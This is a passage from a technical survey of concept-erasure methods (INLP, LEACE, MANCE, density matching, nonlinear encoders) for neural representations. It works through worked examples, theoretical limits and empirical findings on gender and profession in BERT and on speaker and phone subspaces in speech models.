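Kumar and colleagues start from conditions that should favour the probe. Some coordinates depend only on the concept to be erased, the rest depend only on the other concept, and the first group is enough to classify every training input correctly. A probe is *clean* if it uses only that first group. They study the max-margin probe, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training input. (Logistic regression on linearly separable data converges to the same boundary if training continues indefinitely.) They prove that this probe is not clean if the other concept's coordinates can separate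 the classes among the inputs nearest to the clean probe's boundary.

The proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the other concept's coordinates while keeping the total length of its weights fixed. For example, if the original weights are multiplied by 0.99, a loss of only 1%, the weight on the other concept's coordinates can be √(1 − 0.99²), or 14% of the total length. If the tilt is small enough, the nearest inputs move further from the boundary. Inputs that were further away may move closer, but they stay further away than the nearest inputs originally were.

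Kumar and colleagues illustrate the result with gender and profession in two dimensions. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the first coordinate is positive for men and the second is positive for professors:

| Person | Representation | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
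| Female professor | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The clean gender probe uses the first coordinate and has a margin of 1, while the max-margin probe adds the two coordinates and has a margin of 1.41. When INLP removes the max-margin probe's direction, male professors and female nurses land on the same point, so no classifier can tell their professions apart. A second round of INLP removes the only direction left.

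INLP can also make a frozen classifier biased. Suppose a profession classifier uses only the sign of the second coordinate, so it ignores gender. One round of INLP would move a male professor at (2, 1) to (½, −½), and the classifier would now output "nurse". Female professors at (−3, 1) would move to (−2, 2) and still be classified as professors.

None of this requires correlated labels, because the max-margin probe depends on where the points are, not on how common they are. If the four kinds of people are equally common, LEACE erases gender completely here and preserves profession. Men average (2, 0) and women (−2, 0), so LEACE changes only the first coordinate, moving every professor to (−1, 1) and every nurse to (1, −1).

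LEACE's predictor of gender also gives the two coordinates equal weight, so the tilt that Kumar and colleagues describe is harmless in a predictor. INLP causes the damage by deleting the direction of the weights instead of the direction in which the class averages differ.

### Classifiers that never used the concept

Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained to ignore the erased concept. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, using pairs from the MultiNLI dataset. Contradictions in that dataset often contain negation words such as "nobody" and "never", so they chose negation as the concept to erase. They trained the classifier only on pairs without such words, froze it, and ran INLP on data in which the contradiction and negation labels agreed for a chosen share of the inputs.

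Erasing negation, which should have made no difference to this classifier, reduced its accuracy to chance at every level of agreement except 50%, where the labels are uncorrelated. On two collections of tweets, where the erased concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels correlated. Accuracy also fell with prolonged erasure when the main classifier was retrained after each round.

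Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the concept to erase. The two labels agreed in 80% of examples. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, and it relied on length more than it had before INLP.

In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept with INLP and treat a drop in the model's performance as evidence that the model was using the concept. Kumar and colleagues point out that this method would have led to the wrong conclusion about all of these classifiers.

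Their experiments are weaker evidence against INLP in particular. When the labels were uncorrelated, a probe for negation scored about 50%, so the vectors apparently contained no linear information about it. With correlated labels, the probe could succeed only by using information about contradiction. Suppose a network stores concept B and nothing about concept A, but their labels correlate. The average vectors with and without A then differ along B's direction, and any affine eraser that prevents linear probes from detecting A must delete that direction. LEACE would do this in one round, however weak the correlation. That would explain why accuracy fell to chance whenever the labels were correlated. Damage to B after erasing A therefore doesn't show that the network encodes A.

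Kumar and colleagues found related problems with adversarial training, in which a network learns its main task while also learning to prevent a probe from detecting the concept. On MultiNLI, this reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's reliance on negation. When they started from a classifier that ignored negation, adversarial training made it rely on negation. They conjecture that any method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways.

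LEACE avoids some of these failures. It works from class averages, so the few inputs nearest to a boundary have no special influence. As the previous section showed, no affine eraser that guards A leaves more of B available to a newly fitted linear probe than LEACE does.

A regularised probe may still do worse than it has to, depending on the eraser. Holstege and colleagues compared LEACE with their own eraser, SPLICE, by refitting a regularised classifier after applying each. As the correlation between the labels grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and on the combination of labels where the classifier did worst. The two erasers delete the same directions, so the gap would disappear without regularisation.

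### Correlated labels

A better eraser doesn't remove the effect of correlated labels. As in the earlier example of labels that agree on 90% of inputs, suppose a network stores two balanced concepts in separate coordinates, x = (A, B). If the labels have correlation r, erasing A with LEACE turns x into (0, B − rA), and the R² of a linear prediction of B falls from 1 to 1 − r².

With r = 0.6, the labels agree on 80% of inputs, and the second coordinate becomes B − 0.6A:

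| A | B | Share of inputs | B − 0.6A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −0.4 |

The linear R² of B falls to 0.64, but its accuracy stays at 100%, so whether the erasure appears to damage B depends on which metric a researcher reports.

Noise makes the damage visible in accuracy too. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to B's coordinate, the best linear probe gets 98% of inputs right before erasure and 83% after. Nearly all the errors after erasure are on inputs where the labels agree, because LEACE has moved those inputs closer to the threshold.

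He and colleagues derived a formula for this pattern. Let β again be the difference in how common one label is between the two groups of the other, here how common B is with and without A. Suppose a linear score separates inputs with and without B by Δ standard deviations when they have the same value of A. Now take pairs in which one input has both concepts and the other has neither. If A did not affect the score, the AUROC for B on these pairs would be Φ(Δ/√2). Guarding A lowers it to

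Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

For pairs that go against the correlation, where one input has only B and the other has only A, the AUROC rises to Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2). If Δ is 2 and β is 0.6, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.71 for the first kind of pair and rises to 0.99 for the other. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the eraser leaves Δ unchanged. Its predictions tracked the losses that He and colleagues measured across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs.

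The correlation in their chest X-rays is even stronger. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one, so β is 0.77. By the same formula, guarding chest-tube status would leave less than a quarter of the separation between patients with both a chest tube and pneumothorax and patients with neither.

Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes from image vectors of celebrity photographs, then measured accuracy on the five other attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. Their nonlinear eraser, MANCE++, kept the average loss within one percentage point for 39 of the 40 erasures when measured on the least correlated five, but for only 19 when measured on the most correlated five. The loss also depended on the eraser. For Obliviator, another nonlinear eraser, the counts were 15 and 2. LEACE and INLP kept the loss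 within one point for most or all erasures, but nonlinear probes could still predict the erased attribute 4 to 7 points better than the majority-class baseline.

### What perfect erasure costs

An eraser that stops every predictor from recovering A has to do more damage when the labels for A and B correlate. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the erased vectors and A. A probe for B must then output "B present" equally often for inputs with and without A, because the vectors it reads are independent of A.

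In the example with r = 0.6, B is present in 80% of the inputs with A and 20% of those without. After A is perfectly erased, a probe must output "B present" at the same rate in both groups. If it does so half the time, it is wrong on at least 30% of each group, and any other rate gives an average error at least as high. So a perfect eraser can't leave B more than 70% predictable, however well the network separates the concepts. LEACE can leave B 100% predictable only because it doesn't remove A perfectly, and a nonlinear probe can still recover A from the four values in the table.

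As described earlier, a perfect eraser can keep at most H(X | A) bits of information about the representation X. Here X is the pair (A, B), so this limit is the uncertainty about B that remains once A is known, which is 0.72 of B's original 1 bit.

*Fundamental Limits* also gives bounds for an eraser that may leak a little. Suppose it has to keep at least u bits of information about X. The smallest leakage it can achieve lies between

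u − H(X | A) and u × I(A; X) / H(X)

with zero as the lower bound if the first expression is negative. In the example, X contains 1.72 bits. An eraser that keeps one of them must leak at least 0.28 bits about A, and the best such eraser leaks no more than 0.58. This trade-off is a property of the representation and the labels together. It would be a mistake to treat it as a defect of any particular eraser.

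### Shared directions

Samanta and colleagues placed A and B at opposite ends of one axis in their networks but sampled them independently. Erasing B with LEACE cut B's AUROC from 0.853 to about chance and more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. Correlated labels cannot explain this damage, because A and B were independent. A better affine eraser would not have prevented it, because it too would have had to delete the shared axis.

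The networks could not have fully separated A and B even before erasure, because the axis encodes only the difference between their sizes. An input with A at 0.3 and no B contributes the same vector as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

Samanta and colleagues also froze the hidden vectors and trained the output weights to suppress the prediction of B. The AUROC for B fell to 0.504, much as it did under LEACE, but the error on A did not change. The hidden vectors still contained the information about B, and restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised the AUROC for B to 0.820. So removing B from the output without harming A did not show that an eraser could separate the two.

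Two directions can also be close without being identical. Let u and v be unit vectors for A and B, with a cosine of s between them. Then

u = sv + √(1 − s²) n

where n is a unit vector at right angles to v. A linear map that deletes v and preserves u has to turn √(1 − s²) n into u, which is why it must stretch some vectors by the factor given earlier, 1/√(1 − s²), or 7.1 when s is 0.99. If the map may not lengthen any vector, then at that cosine it can delete v only by displacing u by at least 86% of its length.

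The stretching is a problem for a frozen network, which was trained on vectors of ordinary length. For a newly fitted probe, a high cosine may matter little. Suppose two independent concepts, each +1 or −1, lie along u and v in a plane, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every direction. At a cosine of 0.9, erasing one concept leaves the other's linear R² almost unchanged at 0.95. At 0.99, erasure lowers R² from 0.75 to 0.67. Most of the loss at 0.99 comes from the overlap between the directions, which makes both concepts harder to decode even before erasure. The cosine between two concepts' directions is therefore a poor measure of how much erasing one will damage the other.

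Shared directions can arise in training as well. Samanta and colleagues trained 240 networks with A and B sampled independently, and 13 of them put the two in nearly opposite directions (a cosine below −0.9). When A and B were prevented from occurring together, 116 of 240 networks put them in nearly opposite directions. Preventing co-occurrence also made both features slightly rarer, so mutual exclusivity may not be the only cause. Still, correlated labels probably sometimes lead networks to represent concepts along shared directions, in which case both the correlation and the shared directions would contribute to the damage. These are small networks trained on synthetic features, and it is unclear how often language models do the same.

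### Telling the causes apart

A researcher should first check that A is decodable on data where it doesn't correlate with B. If it isn't, the eraser meant to remove A has probably been removing B instead, as in the MultiNLI experiment. The table shows the results that three further checks would give if the damage had only one cause.

| Check | Poor eraser | Correlated labels | Shared directions |
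|---|---|---|---|
| Erase A with LEACE and fit a new, unregularised probe for B | Avoidable loss disappears | Loss of R² remains | Loss remains |
| Refit the eraser and the probes on data with uncorrelated labels | Loss may remain | Loss disappears | Loss remains |
| Compare A's direction within each group of B with B's own direction, after whitening | Right angles | Right angles | Overlap |

These checks need more than accuracy, which stayed at 100% in the four-point example while R² fell by a third. For a classifier that stays frozen, Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on the inputs where the usual correlation fails and comparing it with the accuracy of a classifier trained without access to the concept. If the frozen classifier gets 60% of those inputs right after erasure and the comparison classifier gets 80%, the *spuriousness score* is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25.

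Balancing the labels is the most direct way to separate correlation from shared directions, but there may be too little data. Of the 19,237 chest X-rays, only 170 show a tube without pneumothorax. A balanced set with 170 images of each of the four combinations would contain 680 images. That is fewer than the 768 dimensions of the vectors, so an eraser fitted to it would be unreliable.

The comparison within groups can use all the images. He and colleagues split the covariance that LEACE removes into two parts:

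Cov(x, A) = average covariance within the groups of B + q(1 − q)(a₁ − a₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of inputs with B, a₁ and a₀ are the averages of A with and without B, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the corresponding average vectors. The last term arises because the labels correlate. In the four-point example, the covariance of (A, B) with A is (1, 0.6), which splits into (0.64, 0) within the groups and (0.36, 0.6) from the correlation. B's coordinate therefore covaries with A only because the labels correlate. If the network instead stored only the sum of two independent concepts, all the covariance would be within the groups and lie along the one direction that also encodes B.

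## What does linear erasure leave behind?

LEACE stops a fitted linear probe from predicting a concept, but the concept may still be fully recoverable. In the previous section's four-point example, where A and B agree on 80% of inputs, LEACE leaves the single number x = B − 0.6A. The average of x is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0 over inputs with A and also 0 over inputs without A, so A is linearly guarded. But the sign of x gives B, and its size is 0.4 when the labels agree and 1.6 when they differ, so the two together determine A exactly.

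The sign alone matches A 80% of the time, so a linear classifier with its threshold at zero is 80% accurate on a linearly guarded concept. The guarantee allows this because it covers convex losses but not every threshold rule. A convex loss penalises an error more heavily the further the input is from the threshold. Here 80% of inputs lie 0.4 on the right side and 20% lie 1.6 on the wrong side. Since 0.8 × 0.4 equals 0.2 × 1.6, the gains and losses from a small slope cancel. Larger slopes increase the loss, so a fitted probe has a slope of zero. Accuracy and AUROC ignore distance from the threshold, and the AUROC is 0.64 if x itself serves as the score for A. If the labels agreed on 99% of inputs, the sign would match A 99% of the time, and A would still be linearly guarded after LEACE.

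As in the earlier example with 90% agreement, anyone who knows B can recover A with a single cut. He and colleagues found the same kind of leftover signal in chest X-rays. After LEACE, an attacker with only the erased vectors predicted chest tubes less well than is possible from the diagnosis alone, but chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Such a signal can remain even when the labels are uncorrelated. LEACE deletes only one direction for a two-valued concept, so if A has one direction among inputs with B and another among inputs without B, some linear signal remains in at least one group.

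### What a later classifier can reveal

Researchers often erase gender and then train a linear classifier for something else, such as profession, expecting its predictions to be independent of gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, examined when this expectation is justified. (Log-linear models include logistic regression and its version for several classes.)

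They proved that if no threshold rule can predict gender from the erased vectors, the outputs of a binary linear classifier can't reveal it either. Someone who sees only such an output can repeat it, reverse it or ignore it when guessing gender, and each of these amounts to a single threshold on the erased vector.

LEACE does not guarantee this condition. The proof uses predictors that output only two probabilities, one for each side of a threshold. In the four-point example, a predictor that outputs 0.8 for positive x and 0.2 for negative x has a log loss of 0.72 bits on A, compared with 1 bit for the best constant guess. So x is guarded against ordinary logistic regression but not against these predictors, and the output of a perfect classifier for B would match A 80% of the time.

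A related result assumes that A is balanced and that no linear classifier predicts it with accuracy more than ε above chance. For any binary linear classifier, the frequency of each output may differ between examples with A and examples without A, but the two differences sum to at most 4ε. In the example, the advantage over chance is 0.3 and each difference is 0.6, so the total of 1.2 equals the limit.

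Classifiers with more than two classes can leak more. They compute a linear score for each class and output the class with the highest score, and choosing the highest is not a linear operation. Suppose a four-class classifier computes the scores

−3x − 2, −x, x and 3x − 2

The first class scores highest at −1.6, the second at −0.4, the third at 0.4 and the fourth at 1.6, so the predicted class identifies the point and therefore the value of A. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a multiclass classifier can recover a concept this way whenever a set of hyperplanes divides the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. The linearity of a language model's final layer therefore does not prevent it from recovering an erased concept, as choosing among words is a multiclass decision. Earlier work had argued that linearity would prevent this.

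One experiment used the BERT representations of biographies after erasing gender with RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear adversary. Linear probes for gender then scored at most two points above the majority baseline. Binary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions revealed little about gender. But classifiers trained to reveal gender through arbitrary output classes recovered almost all of it with only four to eight classes. An ordinary profession classifier isn't trained to reveal gender, so it may reveal much less.

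### Matching whole distributions

To guard A against every probe, an eraser has to give inputs with and without A the same distribution, and not just the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to do this with an orthogonal projection. They measure the remaining difference between two classes by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within class 1 + average similarity within class 2 − 2 × average similarity between the classes

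The similarity of two vectors x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. With this measure of similarity, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The researcher decides how many dimensions to keep, and gradient descent finds a projection with a low MMD. The method works better after LEACE, because minimising the MMD does not explicitly equalise the class averages.

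The table gives the accuracy of new nonlinear probes on the BERT biographies, where always guessing the same gender is 53.5% accurate. KRaM is an older method that trains a neural network as the eraser.

| Eraser | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then density matching, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then density matching, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

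Density matching is useful evidence about disentanglement because it guards A against more kinds of probe while keeping the eraser linear. As with any affine eraser, the edit gives no advantage to a linear probe or to a neural network, which could apply the same projection in its first layer. The 65.5% accuracy on profession therefore can't come from the eraser having computed profession.

However, a projection may have to delete much of the representation. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions means deleting 618, whereas LEACE deletes one. In the four-point example, the only affine map that gives both classes of A the same distribution sends every input to a single point. On tweets labelled by dialect as a proxy for race, Saillenfest and Lemberger kept only 15 dimensions, and a probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%.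 KRaM did better on both, with 53.7% accuracy on race and 73.9% on sentiment.

### Edits that follow the data

MANCE, the method that Avitan and colleagues introduced, is nonlinear but restricts how each vector may move. They assume that the vectors a network computes for real inputs lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Edits along this manifold should do less damage to other concepts. MANCE repeats three steps:

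1. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
2. Use a nonlinear probe for the concept to find the direction in which moving the vector would change the prediction fastest. Keep only the part of it that lies along the neighbours' main directions, with more weight on directions in which they vary more.
3. Remove some of the vector's component along the resulting direction, without moving it further than a set fraction of its average distance from its neighbours.

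A variant, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and a second projection that removes the largest differences between the classes' covariances.

Avitan and colleagues tested these methods in 119 settings. Eighty were the tests on celebrity photographs described earlier. In the other 39, they erased sycophancy, gender or safety from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters.

In the language models, with the loss on the control concept limited to one percentage point, a nonlinear probe still beat the majority baseline by an average of 19.1 points after LEACE. Applying MANCE after LEACE reduced this margin to 1.5 points. The benefit of adding MANCE depended on the concept, since linear erasers already removed sycophancy. Gender was harder to remove, but with the loss limit raised to five points, MANCE++ brought the probe to within half a point of the baseline in 12 of 13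 models.

One experiment tested the manifold assumption by letting MANCE++ step in any direction, at the same average step size. This left 6 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the damage limit in more settings. So following the neighbours' directions seems to matter, and the extra nonlinear training alone doesn't explain the results.

The averages need some care because they include only the settings in which a method stayed within the damage limit, which at one point was 33 of the 39 for MANCE++. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best round of each run by its test scores, so the reported leakage is probably lower than it would be on new data.

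The damage measure is also a problem for a claim of disentanglement, because it counts any rise in control accuracy as zero damage. MANCE doesn't use the control concept's labels, so its training doesn't reward making that concept easier to read. But a nonlinear edit could still do so by accident, and the measure would not show it.

### Reconstructing everything except the concept

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that replaces each vector x with a new vector z. A decoder then tries to reconstruct x from z and the true label of A. Training minimises

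‖x − d(z, A)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, A)

where d is the decoder, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) measures statistical dependence. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if z and A are independent. Since the decoder already receives A, z doesn't have to contain it, but z does have to contain everything else that the decoder needs.

If z is independent of A, the information it keeps about the representation is

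I(X; Z) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A)

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so z keeps H(X | A) bits, the upper limit given earlier for a perfect eraser. This guarantee is much stronger than linear guardedness because it covers every possible probe for A. But it applies only if training achieves both perfect independence and perfect reconstruction, which it may not.

Even then, the guarantee does not cover B specifically. In the four-point example, suppose the encoder outputs the product A×B, which is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ. The product is +1 for 80% of inputs with A and 80% of those without, so it is independent of A. A decoder that is also given A can multiply it by the product to get B, so reconstruction is perfect, but a probe given only the product predicts B correctly just 50% of the time.

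No deterministic eraser that removes A completely can do better here, but a randomized one can. For example, it can output B but reverse it for a random three-eighths of the inputs on which the labels agree. The output is then independent of A and matches B 70% of the time, which is the maximum for a perfect eraser. An encoder can therefore keep as much information as possible about the representation and still give a poor lower bound for B.

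On the BERT biographies, the encoder preserved much of the information about profession. Nonlinear probes predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, against a baseline of 53.7%, and profession with about 74% accuracy. At similar gender leakage, profession accuracy was about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator used the profession labels. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

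#### Varying the dependence between concepts

The theory assumes that everything in the representation other than A is independent of A. Simai and colleagues tested what happens when this is false, using synthetic inputs with three normally distributed numbers, U₀, U₁ and U₂. They divided the inputs into four equally common classes according to the quartile of

s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) × noise

The class is independent of U₀ when α is 0 and is the quartile of U₀ when α is 1. The other two numbers are always independent of the class. A fixed nonlinear map turned the three numbers and the class into a 16-number vector. Simai and colleagues trained a new encoder and decoder at each of nine values of α.

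A nonlinear probe for the class stayed near chance (25%) at every value of α. U₁ and U₂ remained almost perfectly recoverable. The R² for U₀ fell gradually as α rose, but most of it remained at α = 0.5.

The damage here comes from the dependence in the data, not from shared directions, since the map copies U₀ into its own coordinate. When α is 1, for example, an encoder that hides the class can preserve where U₀ lies within its quartile, but not which quartile it is in.

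#### When the transformation creates the separation

A flexible transformation can also separate concepts that the original network did not. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a transformation to do this. They measure the overlap between two concepts as the share of one concept's score that disappears when LEACE erases the other. For linear R² and single-number labels, this share is the ρ² from earlier. Training the transformation to reduce this overlap before applying existing erasers raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by about 22 points on average, at comparable leakage. The transformation is useful for building a classifier, but the separation it produces is not evidence about the original network.

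### Naming the probe family

A low leakage score applies only to the probes that produced it. In one of the tweet datasets that Simai and colleagues used, always guessing the more common dialect label was right 50.1% of the time. After erasure, a four-layer neural network scored 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. Reporting only the neural network's score would have hidden most of the remaining signal.

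Whether a test detects what erasure leaves behind also depends on the amount of data. A permutation test for any dependence between the erased vectors and the label found none in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets each, but found dependence in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. On the unedited BERT vectors, it found dependence in every sample of 1,000.

Probes trained after an edit can miss information that is still present. Simai and colleagues edited the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B with an older affine method that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic prompts. Probes trained on the edited states detected toxicity 71.3% of the time, down from 86.8%. But the edit was invertible, so it preserved the information. After they reversed the edit, new probes scored 84.9%.

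Conclusions should therefore specify the probe family for both concepts, the metric and the baseline. In the LEACE result, a refitted linear probe predicted profession with 78.1% accuracy after an affine edit had linearly guarded gender on the data used to fit the edit. "BERT encodes profession separately from gender" is too broad a summary of that result. For the encoder, nonlinear probes scored about 74% on profession and 56% on gender, where a constant guess gets 53.7% for gender. If a probe also received the other concept's label, the conclusion should include that too.

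## What has erasure found about gender and profession, and about speakers and speech sounds?

Erasing gender from the BERT vectors lowered the profession classifier's accuracy by only two points and made it much less biased. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues measured bias as the gap, within each profession, between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier labelled correctly. The root mean square of this gap over the 28 professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in the profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

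Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. LEACE gives women and men the same average vector overall, whereas the gap compares women and men within a single profession. He et al. used LEACE to erase attributes from photographs of faces, and could still detect those attributes among photographs with the same task label in all four image models they tested. The refitted profession classifier probably used a similar leftover signal.

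The 78.1% is a lower bound on how well a linear probe can predict profession without gender only if the erasure also works on new biographies. Belrose and colleagues fitted the eraser and trained the probes on the same data, which hides any failure of the erasure to generalise. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate data for the eraser, the probes and the test.

### Four measures and five estimators

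Leakage and interference describe what an eraser leaves behind. Naowarat and colleagues also looked at what it removes. They treat a concept as occupying a *subspace*, a set of directions within the representation, and they add two measures of the subspace itself:

- *Retention* is a probe's accuracy on the concept when it sees only the subspace.
- *Purity* is its error rate on a second concept when it sees only the subspace.

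Leakage is reported as an accuracy and interference as an error rate. Ideally, retention and purity are high while leakage and interference are low. A lower bound on disentanglement depends only on leakage and interference.

They compared five ways of estimating a subspace, along with a baseline of random directions:

- *Logistic regression* takes the weights of an ordinary linear probe.
- *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) finds directions in which classes differ most relative to the spread within each class.
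- *Centroid PCA* takes the directions spanned by the class averages.
- The *covariance* method takes the directions in which the representation covaries with the labels, as SAL does.
- LEACE takes the part of each vector that it would subtract.

All five methods found a subspace from which a probe could predict gender as well as it could from the full vectors, with at least 99.1% accuracy. After the logistic regression or LDA subspace was deleted, a new probe still predicted gender with about 99% accuracy. Deleting the subspace found by any of the other three methods reduced accuracy to between 58.2% and 58.6%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

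So even if one subspace predicts gender almost perfectly, others may too. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes gender redundantly, and they warn against inferring a concept's geometry from a single estimator. The redundancy is limited, though, since deleting just one direction for gender, with either LEACE or the covariance method, removes most of what a linear probe can use.

The table shows the results for profession, with gender as the second concept. All figures are percentages. The last row gives the ideal values, which come from probes on the full vectors and from constant guesses.

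| Profession subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroid PCA | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and it matches the covariance method almost exactly on leakage and interference. Both matches follow from the algebra. The first occurs because the part of a vector that LEACE subtracts depends only on the best linear predictions of profession, and LDA gives a probe equivalent information. The second occurs because LEACE deletes the same directions as the covariance method, and Holstege and colleagues proved that refitted linear probes perform equally well after any projections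 that share this property. LDA, like INLP, deletes the directions of a probe's weights instead, so the class averages still differ afterwards.

### Gender survives less well than profession

Erasing gender with LEACE barely reduced the accuracy of predicting profession, from 74.7% to 73.5%. Erasing profession reduced the accuracy of predicting gender much more, from 99.1% to 84.9%.

LEACE deletes more directions for profession than for gender, but the number of directions doesn't explain the damage by itself, because deleting a random subspace of similar size left gender accuracy unchanged. Naowarat and colleagues infer that the profession and gender subspaces overlap, but correlated labels could produce the same result, because profession is a clue to gender in these biographies. A probe predicted gender with 73.4% accuracy from the part that LEACE subtracts, which contains only predictions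 of profession. Repeating the experiment on biographies with balanced labels would show how much of the overlap is due to BERT.

The lower bound holds whatever caused the damage. A linear probe can predict gender with at least 84.9% accuracy after an affine eraser has reduced accuracy on profession to 30.0%, the same as always guessing "professor". This is the cleanest bound from the biographies because the eraser, the probes and the test used separate data, and the probe for profession did no better than guessing. The 73.5% for profession is a weaker result because accuracy on gender was still about five points above the guessing rate.

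LEACE generalised less well when Naowarat and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned to predict profession. After erasure, a new probe predicted gender with 68.5% accuracy, 15 points above guessing, and profession with 38.0%, eight points above guessing. Fine-tuning had also spread profession across the representation, so that a random subspace predicted it with 84.1% accuracy, as well as the full vectors did. Profession would therefore survive the deletion of almost any single direction, and its survival after the erasure of gender is weak evidence about how the two concepts are related.

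### Nonlinear probes on the biographies

The bounds are lower when the eraser also has to defeat nonlinear probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger also varied how many dimensions their density-matching eraser kept. With 200 dimensions, nonlinear probes scored 57.3% on gender and 68.1% on profession, and with 100, they scored 55.1% and 61.5%. Going from 200 dimensions to 50 lowered the probes' accuracy by about three points on gender and 14 points on profession.

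*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* compares several language models on the same biographies. After the best of five earlier erasers was applied, nonlinear probes could still predict gender 8 points better than guessing from ordinary BERT vectors, and 14 points better from the vectors of a BERT model fine-tuned for profession. Obliviator brought gender prediction close to the guessing rate. It preserved about as much information about profession on GPT-2 as on BERT, and more on Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, the loss of profession information on DeepSeek was mild.

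The study interprets this as evidence that more capable models disentangle gender and profession better. The correlation between the labels can't explain the differences, because the biographies were the same for every model. But the vectors also differed in size and in how they were produced. BERT's were the 768 numbers for one special token, while DeepSeek's were 4,096 numbers averaged over the whole text. An eraser trained on profession labels may compute profession as well as preserve it, so the results without those labels are better evidence. Without them, DeepSeek and Llama still did better than BERT, by similar amounts.

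### Speakers and speech sounds at nearly right angles

Speaker and speech sound are much less correlated as labels than gender and profession, since every speaker of a language uses roughly the same sounds. *Self-supervised* speech models learn from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting the next stretch of audio. They produce one vector for each frame, which is 10 or 20 milliseconds of sound. A linear probe can often identify both the speaker and the speech sound, or *phone*, from a single frame's vector.

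Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied how three such models arrange information about speakers and speech sounds. They used recordings of 40 people reading English books aloud, from the LibriSpeech collection. They averaged the vectors for each speaker and for each of 39 phones, then found the main directions in which each set of averages varied. For the top 20 speaker directions in the largest model, the cosine with the closest phone direction averaged only 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

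These small cosines are less striking than they look, because the model's vectors have 512 dimensions, and a random direction in that space would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the closest of 39 others. Untrained networks are a better comparison than random directions. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the top two speaker and phone directions were strongly aligned in an untrained copy of the same model, so training had apparently separated them.

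Mohamed and colleagues also replaced the table of cosines with a single number. They delete the speaker directions one at a time, record how much of the variance between the phone averages remains, and take the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 if the speaker and phone subspaces are at right angles. All six trained models scored high. An untrained copy of one of them, HuBERT, also scored fairly high in its last layers, though below the trained models. Across the layers of each trained model, higher scores went with better phone accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.54 or more. The spread of the phone averages predicted phone accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.94 over all models.

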